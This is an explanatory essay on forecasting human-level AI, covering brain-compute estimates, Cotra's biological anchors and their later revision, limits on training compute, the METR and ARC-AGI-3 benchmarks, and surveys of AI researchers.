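Engineers would not need to copy evolution if they could build a system like the brain directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing speed required.

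One way to estimate the computation needed is to count the signals in the brain. It has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries on average between one signal every ten seconds and one or two per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s should be enough. Another way is to use the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

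Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The estimate is very uncertain because neuroscientists do not know how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking.

An NVIDIA H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Storing even one number for each synapse in the brain would take more than a thousand of these chips, but AI companies own hundreds of thousands. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, computers have been fast enough for some time, and engineers lack the software. Today they produce most of that software by training, so it is more useful to ask how much training it would take.

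### From one childhood to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to answer this question for Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She thought a single model with that effect would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. A biological anchor is an estimate of the necessary computation based on a biological quantity.

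Her smallest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra's largest estimate is based on evolution. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. To estimate how much computation all their brains did at any one time, she used nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber larger animals. About 10²¹ of them, at 10,000 FLOP/s each, do 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, since a computer that ran at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year would do about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

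Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these two. She supposed that a transformative model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolved ones. She then calculated training as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model does per second of experience. *H* is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. *D* is the number of such trials, which she estimated at about 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ for a network with *P* parameters, or adjustable numbers.

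For example, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The horizon is an hour (3,600 seconds), because it takes about that long to see how well somebody has learned a game. With 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP for each second of experience, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2020 that would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

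Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon, which is how long a model must wait for feedback while learning a task. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a research project might wait years for it. She considered horizons from one second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the weight she gave each anchor.

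| Anchor | Starting point | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸, after adjustments | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
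| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after as long as 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that training would take more than any anchor suggested.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP because she doubted that machines would learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3 had already processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Children may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also argued that if 10²⁴ FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have already trained a human-level model and made a fortune.

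In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that the model's estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. If affordable computation grows tenfold every year or two, each order of magnitude adds only a year or two to the wait, so the range of dates is much narrower than the range of computation.

### The forecast that Cotra had to shorten

Cotra turned computation requirements into dates by estimating when somebody could afford them. She assumed that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She arrived at about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

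In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that these figures were close to her overall view in 2020. By the time of the update, she had shortened her own median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on the forecast.

Alexander blames Cotra's assumption about the growth of "effective compute" more than any other. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to figures from Epoch AI that Alexander cites. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient. Over five years, the error in effective compute compounds to a factor of more than 200.

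Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from research on image recognition, where the easy improvements may already have been made. Alexander reports that a later version of the model, with the corrected growth rates, gives a median of 2030 for AGI. He adds that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed her original result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

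The new date could still be wrong for the same reason as the old one, since changing one growth rate can move it by decades. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the assumptions of such models, as others already do for climate and economic models.

### How far have actual training runs come?

Epoch AI has estimated the computation used to train many well-known models. It puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

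| Model | Year | Training (FLOP) | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Developers therefore passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor in 2022. GPT-4, with 20 lifetimes of computation, scored only 27% on the test of general intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues designed. A lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. It might be enough with better methods, because every adult's brain learned with about that much. However, evolution had already shaped that brain before it learned anything.

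Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If this continues, training runs will pass Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP around 2027. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger than Grok 4's training run. Twenty years of fivefold growth is an increase of about 10¹⁴ times, so training runs would reach the evolution anchor a little over 20 years after Grok 4, around 2046.

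### Is there enough power, money and silicon?

The fivefold growth almost certainly cannot last that long. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and uses one kilowatt, including cooling. Training Grok 4 would then have taken about 350 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 1/90,000 of the electricity the world generates in a year. With fivefold growth and no improvement in chips, a single training run would need a year of the world's electricity by about 2032. If chips became 40% more efficient every year, this would happen about two years later.

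To do the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution anchor, the same chips would need all the electricity the world produces in two billion years at the current rate. Chips a thousand times more efficient would still need two million years' worth.

Money would limit growth just as soon. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost about half a billion dollars, which works out to 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's spending limit, 1% of the largest economy's annual output, is now about $300 billion. At Grok 4's price, that would buy 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 600 times Grok 4's total. Training compute growing fivefold a year would reach that level in only four years. The evolution anchor would cost 10²³ dollars, nearly a billion times the world's annual output. Cheaper chips would help, but Cotra expected the price of computation to stop falling after a millionfold drop from its 2020 level, at which point $300 billion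 would buy only about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined the limits set by electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits, though companies might not pay for it. Chips that manufacturers know how to make could therefore supply the computation in the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's adjustments, but would fall far short of the evolution anchor.

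### What better methods change

Cotra's anchors estimate how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, so comparing them directly with recent training runs understates the recent runs. If methods became three times as efficient every year, they were about 240 times as efficient by 2025, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. On that assumption, developers have already passed the adjusted lifetime anchor, and they would pass the short-horizon anchor of 10³¹ FLOP around 2027 if efficiency and training computation both kept growing at the same rates.

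This comparison is less reliable than the one based on physical operations. Researchers estimate efficiency gains from how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result, and that amount varies with the task. A method that makes a network three times as efficient at learning from text may help much less with skills that take months of experience to acquire.

Efficiency matters even more for the evolution anchor, because adding computing power alone can't reach it. The largest reduction in computation would come from replacing natural selection with a better search method. Mutations are random, and selection depends only on how well the whole animal does. Gradient descent trains networks by using backpropagation to improve every parameter at once. For this reason, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the evolution anchor very conservative in *Forecasting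 transformative AI*. He considered Cotra's estimate the best available when he wrote in 2021.

He is probably right about tasks where a system can measure its errors. The advantage is less certain for learning new skills quickly, the ability Cotra was most concerned about. If the only way to judge an improvement in that ability is to test a model after it has learned for a year, gradient descent also can't use the result until the year is over.

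### Does a brain tell engineers what they need?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky rejects basing these estimates on biology. He argues that an evolved brain and an engineered system use resources so differently that one's consumption is almost no guide to the other's needs. Nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will run on 20 watts, as the brain does, and he sees no better reason to forecast it from the number of operations the brain performs. He also argues that the computation required depends on what the designers know, since people who understood intelligence thoroughly could build it with far less.

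Yudkowsky gives the example of Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's processing speed at 10¹³ operations per second and used that figure to predict human-level machines by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in about 2002 but showed no sign of general intelligence, because nobody knew what to run on them. Yudkowsky also cites a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra did in 2020 by forecasting it for 2050.

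Karnofsky replies that the anchors are better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model by crude trial and error. If researchers find a cleverer design, transformative AI will arrive sooner. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect AI earlier than Cotra did. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion, since he expected researchers to discover a new approach long before 2050.

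The reply works only if crude training would eventually succeed, and Karnofsky acknowledges that it might not. Developers would need a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at tasks such as scientific research, and setting this up could be prohibitively difficult. The evolution anchor comes closest to a guarantee, because a process using about that much computation did once produce human intelligence, though possibly with extraordinary luck. But developers cannot afford that much computation, so this anchor does not put a limit on the date. The anchors that require less computation do give dates, but those dates depend on trends in present networks continuing up to human-level ability.

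Alexander observes that since 2020 progress has mostly followed computation, as Cotra assumed, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But most forecasters now agree with Yudkowsky that 2050 was too late a guess. Neither point confirms any anchor, because testing one requires knowing how much computation developers have used when a system reaches the human level.

### Has anyone proved that training can't work?

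Cotra and Yudkowsky both expect some achievable amount of computation to be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to have proved otherwise for systems that learn from data. They argue that learning to behave as people do is intractable, meaning that for every possible method, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. If the work doubled with each added element, a problem with 137 elements would take more operations than the evolution anchor.

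They imagine an engineer with every advantage except unlimited time. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any possible learning method. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than random guessing would. This standard is very low, so if meeting it is intractable, matching people properly must be too.

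The proof links the engineer's task to another problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Somebody receives examples of questions with their answers, and a limit on the length of a program. Either some program within the limit answers every question correctly, or no program within it does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is at least as hard as a large class of problems called NP, for which researchers have failed to find fast general methods despite decades of effort.
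3. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does.
4. She could then solve every problem in NP quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that this is impossible, so her fast method cannot exist.

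Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the third step, which depends on an assumption about the distribution of the data, meaning which pairs of situation and behaviour occur and how often. The examples from Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, including ones constructed to be as hard to learn as possible, but a method that learns human behaviour only has to handle the patterns in human behaviour. The engineer's method could therefore do everything she wanted even if it failed on the constructed examples.

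A problem that is hard in general can still be easy in the cases that matter. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in general, but if all the cities lie along one road, a driver can just go from one end to the other. To repair the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to doing this. It would require a mathematically precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A system whose biases happen to suit human behaviour could learn that behaviour quickly, even though it would fail on most other patterns.

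His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AI. None of the four steps depends on the behaviour being human, so if the reasoning were sound, it would also apply to labelling photographs or translating between languages, because a mathematician could replace those examples with arbitrary patterns in the same way. But neural networks have learned to do both far better than chance.

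Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases either, which is a fair answer to anyone who claims that training on more data is bound to produce AGI. Hirahara's result rules out a fast method that learns every learnable pattern, unless specialists are wrong about NP. Engineers who want human-level intelligence have to rely on systems whose biases suit it, and they can identify such a system only by training it and measuring how its errors fall as the computation grows.

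## How much of human intelligence do present machines have?

No existing test covers all of human-level general intelligence, which includes learning new tasks as well as doing familiar ones. Researchers test abilities separately, and a high score may mean either that a model handles new problems well or that its developers trained it on many similar ones. As of late 2026, machines can do some mathematics that almost no human can, but they are worse than most teenagers at household chores.

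### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that it can use over many steps, then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. It can take the form

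P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
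|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

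The first four rows come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This correction is small compared with the rise of more than 270-fold in three years. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

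The 80% horizon is much shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute puts it at a little over three hours for Mythos Preview, and the writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it usually fails, but the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. Few of the remaining tasks are long, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration early in the year could be a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, agrees in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the number is noisy. She had expected a horizon of about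 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too conservative.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

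A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this easier range mostly during 2024, which may have exaggerated that year's speed-up. This cannot explain the growth since then, because those models were already past that range.

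### Do the tasks resemble real work?

A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two working days, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that the tasks involve no other people, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the tasks but thinks it strange to measure their difficulty by how long people take. Copying out a telephone directory, for example, takes a person much longer than finding the flaw in a business plan, but it is easier.

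METR accepts much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The time horizon also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found that ability was growing exponentially in other fields too, but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

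AI companies have begun to publish internal figures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working alone now succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that work they present as finished can need substantial correction.

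Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures human times with testers who are new to each project, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, most likely because real work is messier than the tests.

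METR's tests are therefore good evidence that models have improved enormously at well-defined technical work, but companies can leave less work to unsupervised models than the results suggest.

### Proving theorems and choosing questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98%. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected many of the problems, but the corrections cannot account for a rise of that size.

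These problems have known answers, but models have also begun to solve problems that nobody had solved before. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that dates from the 1970s. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Their proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The remaining risk is that the statement the computer checked differs subtly from the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm that the two match, the proof belongs in the highest of Chen and his colleagues' three tiers, revolutionary discoveries.

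Models do worse at judging which questions and answers are worthwhile, as METR's November tests showed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement too and often need close supervision.

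Training methods help explain the pattern. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program a million times. But it may take years to learn whether a decision about which line of research to pursue was right, and experts may still disagree. Models can still be very useful to people who supply the judgement. METR concluded in November that AI had helped Anthropic roughly double its pace of progress while human researchers stayed in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

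### Can they learn an unfamiliar game?

Bakshi points out that high scores on existing tests do not show that a system has general intelligence. He builds on the AI researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how many it already has. The non-profit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, designs tests on this principle.

Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the objects behave, then plan a series of moves. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. An AI's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with the median person who completed the same level. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%.

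In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Models like Astra reason privately before each move. Under the Standard harness, Astra loses that reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra did better under the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than under the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it finished faster and at lower cost.

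OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, since most people fail some levels or waste moves. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its complaint.

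The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and it lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves, as human players do. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the Standard harness. Under that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

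The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that its ability to learn depends on what the surrounding software lets it remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. By that standard, Astra can reason well enough but is poor at deciding what information it will need later.

Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of human-level intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, and developers can practise on 25 public examples. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Success at these games is strong evidence that models do more than repeat patterns from their training, but much weaker evidence that they could learn to manage a hospital ward.

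### Learning that lasts

Language models learn slowly during training. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly 100,000 times as much. Once trained, though, a model can learn a new task quickly, from a few examples in its input. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did worse than the person when translating from Kalamang.

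The person still knew some Kalamang the next day, but Gemini could use the language only while the book was in its input, because using a model does not change its network. This weakness is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage.

Developers now work around the problem by letting models save notes, search old conversations and condense long records. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this can work well over a single game, but it is a poorer substitute for learning over months. An experienced nurse notices things she would once have missed, and she could not write down everything that taught her to notice them. A model with a year of notes still has the same network it started with, unless its developers train it again.

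No published test has yet followed a leading model through months of work in an unfamiliar job and compared it with a human beginner, so the case that current models lack lasting memory rests on how they work and on tests of older models. The case is strong, but nobody has measured how much keeping good notes makes up for this weakness.

### Other people and the physical world

Small children beat apes most clearly at social tasks, so social understanding is an obvious ability to test in machines. Bakshi describes mixed results. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others believe or intend. Shapira and colleagues (2024) found that models' performance fell sharply when researchers reworded such problems. Both teams studied models that are now several generations old, and written puzzles leave out most of what people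 do when they interact.

Physical skill remains a weakness, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the winning program for controlling a simulated robot through 50 household chores earned 26% of the possible score. Robots do better where engineers can concentrate on one task. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they can't do the other physical tasks a human driver can, such as loading a dishwasher.

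It is unclear how much robots' failures at physical tasks should count against a claim to AGI, which concerns cognitive tasks. Stephen Hawking could barely move for decades, and nobody thought him less intelligent. But he understood how objects behave, and could have told somebody else how to clear a table. A failure caused by clumsy hands is therefore little evidence about a robot's intelligence, but if the software cannot predict what will happen when the robot pulls a cloth from under a glass, it lacks knowledge that people have.

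### Has AGI already arrived?

In early 2026, the best models were much weaker than Astra, but Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks already argued in their *Nature* comment that they had human-level intelligence. Marcus disagrees, as does Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued again in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text. He thinks children learn how the world works from this visual data, and that a system trained mainly on text cannot learn it.

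Some of this dispute is still about which failures should disqualify a machine. Chen and Marcus would probably both predict that Astra can write a good essay about a legal case but won't remember the case next week without notes. Chen and his colleagues accept the kind of evidence we accept from one another, so they can overlook a missing ability we would rarely think to test in a person.

People also disagree about the facts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Marcus has long expected neural networks to fail on problems unlike those in their training. Astra's success at hidden games counts against a strong version of that view, because it had to discover the rules as it played. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR counts in his favour, since that task had no clear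 standard of success. Chen and his colleagues would have to treat that failure as a lack of expertise that most people share. That is a reasonable reply, because few people could design a useful test of AI. But few people know as much about machine learning as these models do, and those who do usually have better judgement about it.

LeCun's claim is partly a prediction and is harder to test. If a system based on a language model reached the human level after developers had added video, memory and robot bodies, he could attribute its success to the additions.

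If AGI has to match people at learning as well as at existing tasks, the evidence suggests it does not exist yet. Astra falls short on lasting learning and on open-ended judgement, and both matter in almost every skilled job. Someone who defines AGI by success on a broad set of written problems can fairly say it is here.

### Does it count if the machine learns differently?

A machine could produce the same work as a person after learning in a completely different way. Whether that reproduces human intelligence depends on which kind of learning we mean.

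How a machine acquired its skills should not count against it. A student who needed ten attempts to pass an examination may end up knowing as much as one who needed a single attempt. Astra's mathematical ability is no less real because its training used more text than anybody could read in a thousand lifetimes. Psychologists have good reason to care about the difference, since a system that learns so unlike a child may reveal little about how children learn, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the ability.

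Human-level general intelligence also includes the ability to keep learning. Suppose a company gives Astra and a new graduate the same unfamiliar job, and Astra does better in the first week. By the end of the year, the graduate has learned which customers exaggerate, which rules everybody ignores and which of her own habits cause trouble. If Astra has not improved as much, it has matched a human worker's output for a time without having the same ability to learn.

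OpenAI could record the year's work and train a new model on it, and that model might do the job better than the graduate. A critic could object that the company's engineers had done some of the learning, because they chose the material and decided what counted as success. People also depend on teachers, but a teacher does not have to rebuild the pupil's brain after each lesson. The objection would no longer hold if a system could retrain itself every night on what had happened that day, and reliably get better at the job without forgetting how to do others. Such a system would have the ability that the definition requires, even if it learned in a way nothing like a person's.

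## When do forecasters expect machines to pass the human level, and why do they disagree?

Published forecasts of when machines will match or surpass people range from the late 2020s to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. They also use different tests of success and make different assumptions about what companies and governments will do, so a date is hard to interpret without knowing the test and assumptions behind it.

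### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. Some gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, which tends to produce later dates. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

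| Survey taken | High-level machine intelligence (50% chance) | Years away | Full automation of labour (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation 122 years away. A separate survey in 2019 included a small group who had also answered in 2016. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the change was not statistically significant.

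AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but researchers had answered 21 months earlier, before the release of GPT-5 or Astra (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). About 10% of the people invited replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a more balanced sample would have given an earlier date than 2042.

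### Two questions, 69 years apart

In a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would surpass human workers at every task (high-level machine intelligence) and when they would do so in every occupation (full automation of labour). The two forecast dates were 69 years apart, although the questions describe nearly the same achievement. Both questions concern what is feasible rather than what employers adopt, and both leave out jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

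The respondents as a group expect full automation of occupations to come two generations after high-level machine intelligence. But it should come at the same time or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for several occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make people more cautious than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The question about high-level machine intelligence also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the question about full automation did not. Grace and colleagues do not know how much either difference matters.

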